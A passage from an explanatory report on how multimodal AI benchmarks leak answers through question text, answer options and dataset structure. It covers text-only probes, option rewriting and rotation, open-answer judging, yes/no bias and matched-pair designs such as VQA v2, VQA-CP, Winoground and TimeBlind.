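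It is hard to tell which patterns a trained language model uses. Brown and colleagues also built a version with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple checks to an item, such as whether the typical size of the named object is above one metre. The researchers choose the features that the trees can use. For questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, one feature is how often each object took a given place in the correct answers to the training questions. The forest runs in minutes on an ordinary processor.

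Its results are most informative for questions that ask for an object's longest dimension in centimetres. The forest received six features, namely the kind of object and five statistics about that kind in the training folds. It scored 61.4% on a measure that gives partial credit for close estimates, compared with 29.9% for VSI-Bench's own frequent-answer baseline. The average size of that kind of object had a feature importance of 0.968 out of 1, so the forest was mostly answering each question with the object's typical size.

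| Object | Mean size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 90.4 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Kettle | 23.8 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Bed | 216.1 cm | 17.2 cm |
| Ceiling light | 71.8 cm | 55.8 cm |
| Radiator | 146.3 cm | 110.4 cm |

A model that answers "90 cm" for every dishwasher is almost always close enough, but no single answer works for radiators. A designer who sees this can drop the objects whose sizes barely vary or look for scenes where they vary more. Without the random forest, the designer would know only that the size questions are predictable.

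As Brown and colleagues point out, the importance values describe the random forest, and a vision-language model may reach the same answers in another way. The values can also be misleading when features carry the same information. For example, the kind of object had almost no importance, but only because the average size already depends on it.

Features chosen by hand can also leak the correct answer to the forest. One candidate feature for CV-Bench was how often a question's correct answer had been correct for the same pair of objects in the training folds. Calculating this feature requires knowing the answer the forest is supposed to predict, which the tested models aren't given. Brown and colleagues exclude such features from the scores they report.

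The random forest needs questions with a regular structure, from which a program can extract features, so the language model is more practical for benchmarks like MMMU. But its scores for single questions are less dependable than its total score. Brown and colleagues ranked VSI-Bench's questions by how much they seemed to depend on learnable patterns, first using Qwen2-7B as the probe and then Llama 3 8B. The rank correlation was 0.58, and the two lists of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions shared 59.7% of their questions, compared with about 21% if the lists were unrelated. The choice of probe therefore affects which questions a designer would prune.

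### Whether tested models can learn the same patterns

The probe trains on reference answers from the test set, which tested models should never see, so it may measure a weakness that those models can't exploit. If 90% of a benchmark's answers about books happen to be "nearer", the probe learns this from the answers to other questions about books, which tested models should not have.

However, other data can contain the same patterns as the test set, especially if the same program generated both. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's generation procedure to produce 10,000 new questions from scenes in the training portions of its source datasets. They then trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model, on these questions and the videos, and tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the video.

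| | With video | Text only | Input gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 |
| After training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| Change | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

The model had not trained on any of the test questions, yet its text-only score rose almost as much as its score with the video. Someone who saw only the first column would conclude that 10,000 examples had greatly improved the model's understanding of space. This result is a strong answer to the objection, at least for benchmarks whose generator or source data are public. It doesn't cover patterns that occur by chance only in the test sample.

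Always giving the most frequent answer scores 34.0% on VSI-Bench, so the first 8.1 points of the 18.8-point text-only gain only bring the model up to that level. The remaining 10.7 points must come from more specific patterns, such as the typical size of each object.

The 20.4-point gain with the video and the 18.8-point gain without it could partly involve different questions, so shortcuts may account for less than 18.8 of the 20.4 points. The model might have learned to measure some rooms properly when it had the video, and relied on typical sizes when it didn't. Comparing the answers question by question would help to settle this, because questions that the model learns to answer correctly only with the video are better evidence of visual learning.

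Brown and colleagues' results for other models suggest that this kind of learning also happens outside their experiment. Five models that they had not trained on the new questions scored between 25.9% and 32.5% on VSI-Bench without the video. A sixth, Cambrian-S, scored 46.9%, slightly more than LLaVA-Video-7B did after its training. That score would be hard to explain unless Cambrian-S had been trained on similar questions.

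A good probe score does not prove that a given model relies on the pattern. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, notes that a successful probe shows only that a cue exists, and that researchers usually use new examples that break the cue to test whether a model relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues tried a weaker test. They split SNLI into the items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong, and tested ordinary models, which see both sentences, on each group. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues, but the first group may also be easier in other ways, so a model that ignored the clues could show the same difference.

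### A text-only model that reads no radiographs

If a benchmark has a public training set, a text-only probe can be trained without any test answers. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o turned radiologists' reports into bullet points and then wrote the questions from those, without seeing the radiographs. MedGemma was the best of the vision-language models compared, at 83.2%. On a sample of 200 cases, it scored 83.8%, while three doctors scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. The paper presents this as the first time an AI system consistently surpassed experts in reading chest radiographs.

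Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the radiographs removed. It ranked first on the held-out test questions, ahead of all the frontier vision-language models in the comparison, and beat the doctors' average by more than 10%. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain this result, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA. The model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

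This result casts more doubt on the earlier comparison with doctors than on the doctors themselves. The three readers were radiology residents, who were still in training and had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. Most of the vision-language models presumably hadn't either. Measuring how much the radiographs add would require training the same kind of model on the same questions with the images included. But a model can come first without the images, so coming first doesn't show that a model is reading them.

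Asadi and colleagues do not say which patterns their model learned. They could plausibly come from the questions about which finding is absent, which make up more than a third of the collection. Reports tend to rule out the same few conditions, so a model could learn which ones are usually the right choice. Pal and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Phi-3.5-vision, a general-purpose model, scored 79.5% on questions about absent findings and 36.4% on questions about present findings. The automatic checks on the questions covered their format, specialist content and clinical accuracy, but not whether someone could answer them without the radiograph.

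### Sets of unanswerable questions

Some benchmarks mix ordinary questions with questions that the image cannot answer, to test whether a model declines when it should. Designers often make the unanswerable questions by altering ordinary ones, which can leave a trace. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained probes to distinguish the two kinds using only the text or only the image. They passed each input through a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and extracted its internal numerical representation just before it would begin to answer. They then trained a small network on these representations with five-fold cross-validation.

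Accuracy alone can be misleading. In one part of the benchmark UNK-VQA, 496 of 807 questions are unanswerable. The text-only probe was right 61.46% of the time, which is exactly what it would get by calling every question unanswerable. He and Chen therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. If the unanswerable questions score 0.9 and 0.4 and the answerable ones 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 75%. A probe with no information gets 50% on average, and one that ranks every unanswerable question above every answerable one gets 100%. For the 807 questions, the AUROC was 49.3%, so the probe found nothing in the text that helped it tell unanswerable questions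 from answerable ones.

Other sets gave away a great deal:

| Test set | Text-only AUROC | Image-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MMAAD (correct option removed) | 100.0% | 49.8% |
| MMIVQD (image that doesn't fit the question) | 50.0% | 84.0% |
| UTabMWP (table cells blanked out) | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| UGeoQA (geometry) | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| UVQA (photographs) | 84.9% | 50.0% |
| VAD-R (He and Chen's own set) | 48.1% | 47.2% |

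In MMAAD, the probe could presumably recognise the unanswerable questions by their shorter lists of options. In UTabMWP, it only had to detect a blank cell and did not need the question. Detecting the blank is part of the intended skill, but a model should also check whether the question needs that cell. UTabMWP would test this if it also contained answerable questions about tables with an irrelevant cell missing.

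These scores measure what a model could learn from such data, so they matter most when developers train models to decline to answer. A model that learned to decline whenever a table has a blank cell would score perfectly on UTabMWP but refuse many reasonable questions about real tables.

### When a probe finds nothing

The near-chance results for VAD-R are only limited evidence that its questions lack patterns a text-only model could exploit. While building the set, He and Chen trained a text-only probe on the same kind of representations and kept roughly the third of the questions that were hardest for it. A similar probe is therefore likely to fail on the remaining questions, even if a different one would succeed. The final check also used only 300 questions, whereas the MMAAD probes were trained on more than 5,500.

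Even a perfect text-only probe would miss some shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI, with A, C or E in each premise and B, D or F in each hypothesis. Each of the nine combinations corresponds to one answer. For example, A with B means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, A with F that it contradicts the premise, and A with D that it does neither. Each code word occurs equally often with all three answers, so a model that reads only one of the sentences can't use it to predict the answer. A model that reads both can get every answer from the code words and ignore the rest of the text.

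Something similar could happen with images. Suppose a benchmark takes its photographs from two collections. Questions about chairs have the answer "yes" for the first collection and "no" for the second, and questions about tables have the opposite answers. Text-only and image-only probes would both score 50%. But a model given both the question and the image could answer everything correctly by recognising the collection, perhaps from the resolution, without detecting any chairs or tables.

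Feng and colleagues found a milder example in the real SNLI data. A probe that read only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the items the first probe had missed. In one item, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise was "camera". Captions that end in "camera" often describe someone smiling at it, so the probe could correctly choose "contradiction". The same kind of model scored 88.3% when it read both sentences, so the effect is comparatively small, but a hypothesis-only probe could not have detected it.

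## Changing the answer options and the answer format

When evaluators withhold an image, video or recording, the model still sees the answer options and may be able to infer the answer from them alone. To find out how much the options contribute, researchers keep the questions but change the options, or remove the options and ask for an answer in the model's own words. Accuracy usually falls, partly because the model loses shortcuts and makes fewer lucky guesses. The new format can also make the questions harder to answer and the answers harder to score.

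### How options give answers away

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* gives two examples of items that models answered correctly without the video, both from EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person video. One item asks how someone works with clay and a clay mould, and only one of the five options mentions a clay mould. The other asks for two materials that someone uses to stir paint, and only one option names two.

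The style of the options is also a clue. In both items, the correct option is a plain statement, while three of the four wrong options contain an adverb such as "carefully" or "enthusiastically". Ruling those three out leaves two options and raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 50%.

EgoSchema used language models to write the questions and options, which may explain the adverbs. The correct option has to describe something that happened in the video, but a language model has to invent the wrong ones and may pad them to sound convincing. Human writers also have habits, but a single language model can repeat the same habit across thousands of items, and the tested models may recognise it because they learned from similar text.

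Some distractors are badly made. They may not answer the question, like the "Rueful tune" option in MuChoMusic. In one item from LVBench, a long-video benchmark, two options are worded identically but only one counts as correct.

Simple rules can exploit some of these clues. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* tests five rules on six video benchmarks: choosing the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, the one most similar to the other options, or the one least similar to them. The best rule for each benchmark beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points, with the largest margin on EgoSchema. Choosing the best rule after seeing the results slightly inflates these margins. Gemini 3.6 Flash, given the questions and options without the videos, beat chance by 6 to 28 points, so it used much more than length and word overlap.

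The position of the correct option can also help a guesser. If C is correct more often than the other options, always choosing C beats chance. On MMMU, choosing the most frequent letter scores 26.8%, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. Designers can fix this by shuffling the options. A model may still prefer a particular letter when it is unsure, but the preference no longer raises its average score.

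For Gemini 3.6 Flash, shuffling the options changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points on any of the six benchmarks. The model may still have changed its answers to individual questions, because gains on some items can cancel losses on others.

### Rewriting the options

*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) contains 384 inconsistencies that reviewers pointed out in machine-learning papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. In the main task, a model sees the relevant part of the paper and chooses which of four options describes the inconsistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the options, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

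Every item asks the same general question, so without the paper, only the options can help a model to beat 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.6%. Selch and colleagues tried several ways to bring this down:

| Options | Accuracy without the paper |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 57.6% |
| Similar lengths | 48.1% |
| Only items whose correct option is the shortest | 46.2% |
| Distractors rewritten according to advice on test design | 41.6% |
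| Short noun phrases | 38.2% |
| Structured records | 34.0% |

A structured record replaces the sentence with labelled fields for the attribute, the claim and the evidence that contradicts it. An option about impossible error bars, for example, would list "error bars" as the attribute, the expectation that they stay above zero as the claim, and the figure in which they drop below zero as the evidence. All four options then have the same form, so they differ less in style.

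With the relevant part of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4% on the original wording and 69.5% on the records, but its input gain rose from 21.8 to 35.5 points. Without the paper, InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 26.3%, close to chance. On the smaller set of items that the researchers also gave to people, it fell from 53.7% to 25.3%.

Eight researchers each answered ten of these items in the original wording. Without the paper, they got 27.5% right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 70.1%. With the relevant excerpt, the researchers scored 77.5% and Gemini 81.6%. Because Gemini could have chosen most of its answers from the wording of the options, its slightly higher score with the excerpt does not show that it reads papers better than researchers do.

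Selch and colleagues also compare people's scores on the original wording with the models' lower scores on the records, and conclude that people are better at the task. That comparison is less convincing because nobody tested people on the records, which may be harder to understand. When the format of these items changed, InternVL3.5-8B's score fell by 20.9 points without the excerpt from the paper and by 28.9 points with it, from 76.3% to 47.4%. Losing shortcuts would not alone explain the larger drop with the excerpt.

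### More options and questions inside the image

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, changed MMMU in three steps and measured accuracy after each:

1. Four language models tried each question ten times without the image and had to choose an option every time. The researchers removed a question if at least three of the models got it right more than five times. They then drew 60 of the remaining questions from each of 30 subjects.
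2. GPT-4o wrote extra distractors to raise the number of options from four to as many as ten. Claude 3.5 filtered them and people reviewed them twice. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.
3. Annotators took screenshots or photographs of a display showing the question, the options and the picture together. The model received only this image and no separate text.

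| Model | MMMU | After the text-only filter | Up to ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% | 43.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

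The filter lowered these models' scores by about five points, although the two columns also use different samples of questions. Adding options had a larger effect. If GPT-4o knew some of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, its score of 64.7% with four options would mean that it knew 53.0% of them. It would then score 59.0% with the longer lists, but it scored 54.0%. On this assumption, fewer lucky guesses account for 5.7 of the 10.7 points it lost, and the other five need another explanation. Yue and colleagues observed that models often choose the option closest to their answer instead of working out a definite one, which goes wrong more often when several options are close. Some of the new distractors may also be defensible answers, despite the two reviews.

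Putting the question inside the image lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.3 points and VILA-1.5-40B's by 21.8, leaving VILA near chance. Poor text recognition doesn't fully explain the differences between models. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B transcribed the text about equally well (87.8% and 88.1% similarity to the original), but LLaVA scored 24.0% and InternVL2 scored 38.0%.

Putting the question in a screenshot also does little to prevent text shortcuts. A model can still read the question, answer it from general knowledge, and ignore the diagram beside it. To check for this, evaluators would have to blank out the diagram and leave the text.

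*MMMU-Pro* estimates that human experts would score 73.0% to 85.4% with ten options. Yue and colleagues adjusted the experts' earlier results on MMMU and assumed that putting the question inside the image would not change their scores.

Models have since scored close to the maximum. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64% as of September 1, 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. Vals AI used the version with four options, on which GPT-4o scored about 64%, so the 90.64% doesn't show how well the model handles ten options or questions inside images. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% but doesn't specify the number of options.

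The text-only filter, which relied on language models from 2024, is also outdated. The 2025 models that Asadi and colleagues tested answered almost half of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly without the images.

### Rotating the options

Evaluators can make guessing less effective without writing new distractors by asking the same question several times with the options in a different order each time. In circular evaluation, a method from the benchmark MMBench, the model answers a four-option question four times. The options move one place each time, so the correct one appears once in every position. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly all four times.

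One method asks a four-option question four times, rotating the options each time, and gives credit only if all four answers are correct. A model that always answers "A" is right once and gets no credit. A model that guesses at random each time gets credit with probability (1/4)⁴, or once in 256. *DatBench*, from the company DatologyAI, applies this method to questions that only make sense with their options. The weakest of the 27 models it tested scored 20% to 30% in the ordinary format and close to zero with rotation.

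The figure of one in 256 is too low for real models, because their guesses are rarely independent. A model that can't answer a question may still choose the same option in every order, perhaps because it is the longest. If that preference is unrelated to which option is correct, the model will get full credit on a quarter of the items. The effective chance level therefore lies between 0.4% and 25%. If the correct option tends to be the longest, the model will do even better, so rotation exposes position bias but not wording that gives away the answer.

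Like the five-run rule in DementiaCare-Bench, rotation penalises unstable answers. A model with an independent 60% chance of being right in each run gets all four runs right only 13% of the time, so guessing may not explain all of the steep drop for weaker models. Averaging accuracy over the four orders avoids this penalty and still evens out the effect of position, but it leaves the chance level at 25%.

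### Asking for an open answer

Removing the options eliminates every clue they contain. *DatBench* did this for AI2D's questions about science diagrams and used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. Mean accuracy across the 27 models, which have one to ten billion parameters, fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. *DatBench* reports that the gap between the two scores is smaller for stronger models, but even the model with the highest multiple-choice score lost nearly 35 points.

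Random guessing can explain only a small part of this 37-point loss. Correcting for chance lowers the four-option score from 77.6% to 70.1%, a loss of 7.5 points. Much of the rest may arise because the model can no longer use clues in the options or eliminate weak distractors. Recognising a correct term is also easier than producing it, and a model that can only recognise the term still has some knowledge of the diagram. The judge may also have rejected correct answers.

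*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* helps separate these explanations because it scores the same open answers in several ways. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered the questions from the six video benchmarks with and without options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini rated how well each open answer matched the text of the correct option from 0 to 100, and a rating of at least 80 counted as correct. Separately, a language model that could not see the video matched each open answer to the option closest in meaning.

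| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open, judged by Claude | Open, judged by GPT | Open, matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

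On EgoSchema, accuracy fell by 58 points according to the first judge, but by only 6.7 when the same answers were matched to options. Many EgoSchema questions ask for a summary of a long activity, and a good summary can differ a lot from the one in the reference option. In other cases, the matched score is too generous. If the correct answer is "a paint brush and a piece of wood", an open answer of "a brush" misses half of it but would probably still match the right option. The two scores therefore give a rough range for what the model could answer without seeing the options, which is narrow for QBench-Video and very wide for EgoSchema.

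The rating threshold that evaluators set for a correct answer affects the drop from multiple-choice to open answers as much as the choice of judge does. Averaged over all the systems tested, the drop was 13.0 points with a threshold of 50 and 42.2 points with a threshold of 90.

Judges can also favour particular models. Selch and colleagues had several models describe inconsistencies in their own words, then used models to rate the descriptions from 1 to 5. When the judges were given the relevant part of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each ranked its own answers first. Gemini gave its own answers 3.06 and GPT-5's 2.70, while GPT-5 gave its own 2.94 and Gemini's 2.80. This was one reason the researchers kept the multiple-choice format.

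Some questions make little sense without their options. This is obvious for questions that ask "which of the following", and *DatBench* rotates the options for these instead of removing them. It is less obvious for other questions. QBench-Video asks how clear the people in a video are, with options from "Good" to "Very poor". Without the options, a model may see exactly what the annotator saw and answer "blurry", but a judge can't tell whether that means "Below average" or "Very poor", so the model can be marked wrong only because it wasn't given the scale.

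Multiple-choice scores can also be wrong because the scorer fails to read a model's answers. When Gemini 3.6 Flash answered QBench-Video's questions without the videos, the official scorer gave it 17.3%, but a more tolerant method gave the same answers 50.8%. The official scorer does not accept a letter in brackets, the format the model used for 562 of the 868 questions. On MMMU-Pro, Vals AI reports 22.8% for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 81.9% for the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash. The Plus score is slightly below chance, probably because answers were cut off or unreadable.

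A compromise is to hide the options until the end. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* tested this with three agents that search a video step by step with tools. Each agent first worked on the open question and saw the options only when it had to give its final answer. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy was within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score. The options had therefore mainly helped the agents choose an answer, and had helped much less with finding the evidence. This method needs no judge, but an agent can still use clues in the options when it makes its final choice.

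### Yes/no questions

A yes/no question has no distractors that could leak the answer, but a model's general tendency to say "yes" can have a large effect on its score. POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that aren't there, asks whether a given object is in a photograph. It limits the effect of a bias toward "yes" by making "yes" the correct answer to only half of the questions.

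POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways. In the random setting, they can be any object that isn't in the photograph, such as a giraffe for a picture of a dinner table. In the popular setting, they are objects that are common in the whole collection, such as a car. In the adversarial setting, they are objects that often appear with those in the photograph, such as a fork. A model that guesses from the rest of the scene will usually reject the giraffe but may well accept the fork.

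The sampling also introduces a pattern in the answers. In the popular setting, questions about absent objects name only common ones, so the answer to a question about an uncommon object, such as a toaster, is always "yes". The models that Madaan and colleagues tested with the wrong photographs didn't exploit such patterns, but a probe trained on questions from this setting probably could.

Balancing the answers doesn't remove a model's tendency to say "yes". It only prevents the tendency from raising the score. Suppose model A answers "yes" for 95% of present objects and 35% of absent ones, while model B does so for 80% and 20%:

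| | Half of the objects present | 80% present | 20% present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 89% | 71% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 80% | 20% |

On a balanced test, A and B have the same accuracy, even though A invents objects much more often. POPE also reports the share of "yes" answers, which does show the difference (65% for A and 50% for B).

POPE's F1 score is less helpful here because it can favor a model that answers "yes" too readily. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes"). On a balanced test, always answering "yes" gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. Model A, which answers "yes" too readily, gets an F1 of 82.6%, while model B gets 80%. Reporting accuracy separately for present and absent objects avoids this problem.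 If evaluators can read the probability that a model assigns to "yes", they can also calculate the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how readily the model answers "yes".

Benchmarks can also give credit only when a model answers a pair of related questions correctly. The general benchmark MME asks two questions about each image, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". It has a score that counts an image only if the model gets both right. Random guessing then succeeds 25% of the time, and a model that always answers "yes" scores zero.

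## Matched questions: experiments that change one thing at a time

Matched items are meant to keep the wording of a question from revealing the answer. The designer finds or makes two similar images, videos or recordings for which the same question has different correct answers. A model that ignores the image, video or recording receives the same text twice, so if it gives the same answer both times, it gets at most one right.

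### How pair scoring works

Asking "Is there a cat?" and "Is there a dog?" about both a cat photograph and a dog photograph gives a complete set of matched items. Evaluators can score each answer separately, or give credit only when a model gets a whole group right. One such group is a question pair, which is one question asked about both photographs. Another is an image pair, which is both questions asked about one photograph.

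| Guesser | Single answers | Question pairs | Image pairs | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" to the cat question, "no" to the dog question | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Additive rule described earlier | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With N answer options per item and m items per group, random guessing gets the whole group right with probability (1/N)ᵐ. A model can score below this chance level. For example, a text-only model that always gives the same answer to the same text scores zero on question pairs.

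The last row shows why two questions are better than one. A rule that only adds a score for the question to a score for the photograph cannot get all four items right. The two items with the answer "yes" contain each question and each photograph once, and so do the two with the answer "no". The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so no threshold can have both "yes" items above it and both "no" items below it.

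If the test contained only the cat question, someone could get full marks without reading it by answering "yes" to the cat photograph and "no" to the dog photograph. Pairing two images with a single question therefore rules out shortcuts that use only the text, but not those that use only the image. Madaan and colleagues found image-only shortcuts in several benchmarks meant to make the image necessary.

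A model can fail a pair even if it detects the difference between the two inputs. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), a paper on video-language models, explains this by splitting a model's preference for one answer into a part that comes from what two videos share and a part that comes from how they differ. Suppose the shared scene contributes 2 points towards "yes", and the difference adds 0.5 for one video and subtracts 0.5 for the other. The totals are 2.5 and 1.5, so the model answers "yes" both times. A model gets a pair right only if the difference outweighs the shared part. Evaluators who can read a model's answer probabilities can tell such a model from one that doesn't detect the difference at all.

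### VQA v2: a second photograph for each question

The first large set of matched photographs was VQA v2. Online workers saw a question, its photograph and the 24 most similar photographs in the collection. They had to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million pairs of questions and photographs, almost twice as many as the original dataset.

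*Making the V in VQA Matter* compares systems trained and tested on the original and balanced questions:

| System | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

All three systems lost six to seven points when only the test changed. After training on the balanced questions, MCB regained most of its loss, while the question-only network regained much less. MCB's lead over that network was 12 points on the original data and 16 on the balanced data, so the balanced score is a somewhat better measure of image use.

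The pair scores were much lower. HieCoAtt answered both members of a pair correctly 13.5% of the time after training on the original data and 17.7% after training on the balanced data. Even with the balanced data, it gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%. The improvement fits the analysis in *V-JEPA-LM*. If a scene appears equally often with each answer and the model's errors are equally large, the shared content's contributions to a training step cancel out, so the model learns only from the differences.

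The balancing was incomplete. Workers couldn't find a suitable second photograph for 22% of the original questions, sometimes because the object was so small that similar photographs didn't contain it, and sometimes because the question had almost no other answer, as with the colour of a banana. The dataset's totals imply that these questions stayed in without a partner, so some of the easiest questions to guess remained unbalanced. In about 9% of pairs, the most common answer was the same for both photographs. Pair scoring is misleading for those pairs, because a model that correctly gives the same answer twice looks as if it ignored the change.

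### VQA-CP: different answers in training and testing

VQA v2's training and test sets have similar answers, so a model can still benefit from any patterns that remain. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues changed the split between training and test questions instead of adding photographs. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, then assigned each whole group to training or testing. For example, "white" and "red" became common answers to "What color" questions in training, while "black" was the most common in the test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made one version from each edition of VQA.

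| System | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| NMN | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The ranking of NMN and SAN reversed, although the photographs and questions came from the same collection. But this experiment changes more than one thing, because each system trained on different questions for each column. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the version trained on VQA v2 relied on common answers. A system may also have seen few colour questions with the answer "black" in training, which makes the task harder even for one that uses the picture.

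VQA-CP became a standard test, and researchers designed methods to do well on it. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found problems with how they used it. Most methods relied on knowing that answers common in the training data were usually rare in the test, and vice versa. If 70% of the training answers to a type of question are "yes", a method can gain points just by answering "no" 70% of the time. VQA-CP also had no separate questions for tuning, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test questions, which let them exploit this reversal without intending to.

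The third problem hid the other two. To check that a method still worked on ordinary questions, researchers usually trained a new copy on VQA v2 and tested that. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2, so reversing their frequencies does little harm, and the copy seemed to work. Accuracy dropped significantly when the version trained on VQA-CP was tested on questions like those it was trained on. The paper also showed that very simple methods, including one that draws answers at random, could beat the best published results on some question types. A high VQA-CP score was therefore not evidence that a model had learned to use images.

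Pairs have a similar weakness because their two answers always differ. A model that uses this rule can guess one answer and reverse it for the other, which raises its chance of getting the pair right from 25% to 50%. Evaluators can prevent this by presenting the items separately, but they can't stop developers from training on data with the same structure.

### Captions with the wrong meaning

Other researchers matched captions instead of questions. ARO, from 2022, tests whether a model can tell a correct caption from one that has the same words in a different order. For a photograph of a horse eating grass, the wrong caption might be "the grass is eating the horse". A model that only checks which objects are present can't choose between the two captions.

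But a reader can reject the second caption without the photograph, because grass doesn't eat horses. Many of the other wrong captions were ungrammatical. Text-only systems that scored how plausible or fluent each caption was could therefore beat vision-language models on such tests. Reordering the words prevented models from picking the right caption by its list of objects, but it introduced this new shortcut.

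SugarCrepe (2023) replaced wrong captions made by fixed rules with fluent, sensible ones written by a language model. It then filtered the items so that text-only scorers ranked the correct caption above the wrong one about half the time. This removes the text-only advantage on average, and only for those scorers. The individual items are still not matched, because each caption is always right or always wrong. A different text-only model might therefore find a pattern that the scorers missed.

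Winoground (2022) uses two photographs for each pair of captions, and each caption is correct for one of them. For example, one pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A text-only scorer gives a caption the same score for both photographs, so it ranks the same caption higher each time and can't get both right.

Winoground's strictest score requires both correct combinations of caption and photograph to score higher than both wrong ones. The chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%, because there are six ways to choose which two of the four combinations score highest. A test that requires four correct yes/no answers has a chance level of 6.25%. Pair scores from tests with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

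NaturalBench (2024) uses the same arrangement with ordinary questions, pairing two photographs with two questions that each have a different answer for each photograph. It uses photographs that an existing model confused and questions that a language model wrote to distinguish them. This method needs no edited photographs, but it selects for whatever is difficult for current models, so a low score doesn't show how often models fail on photographs in general.

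### Videos that differ only in what happens

With video, researchers can keep the objects and background the same and change only the events. For *TimeBlind*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made 600 sets of two short videos and two questions. In one set, a girl walking in a park speeds up in one video and slows down in the other. One question is whether she speeds up, and the other is whether she slows down. The researchers had people record 58% of the videos, took 24% from the internet and simulated the rest. Two reviewers had to approve every item in a set.

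They ran GPT-5 on the sets with one frame per second, then repeated the test with less information.

| GPT-5 receives | Single answers | Question pairs | Video pairs | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 77.3% | 58.5% | 67.2% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 14.8% | 32.3% | 4.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 10.7% | 23.2% | 3.0% |
| No video | 47.3% | 9.4% | 26.6% | 1.5% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

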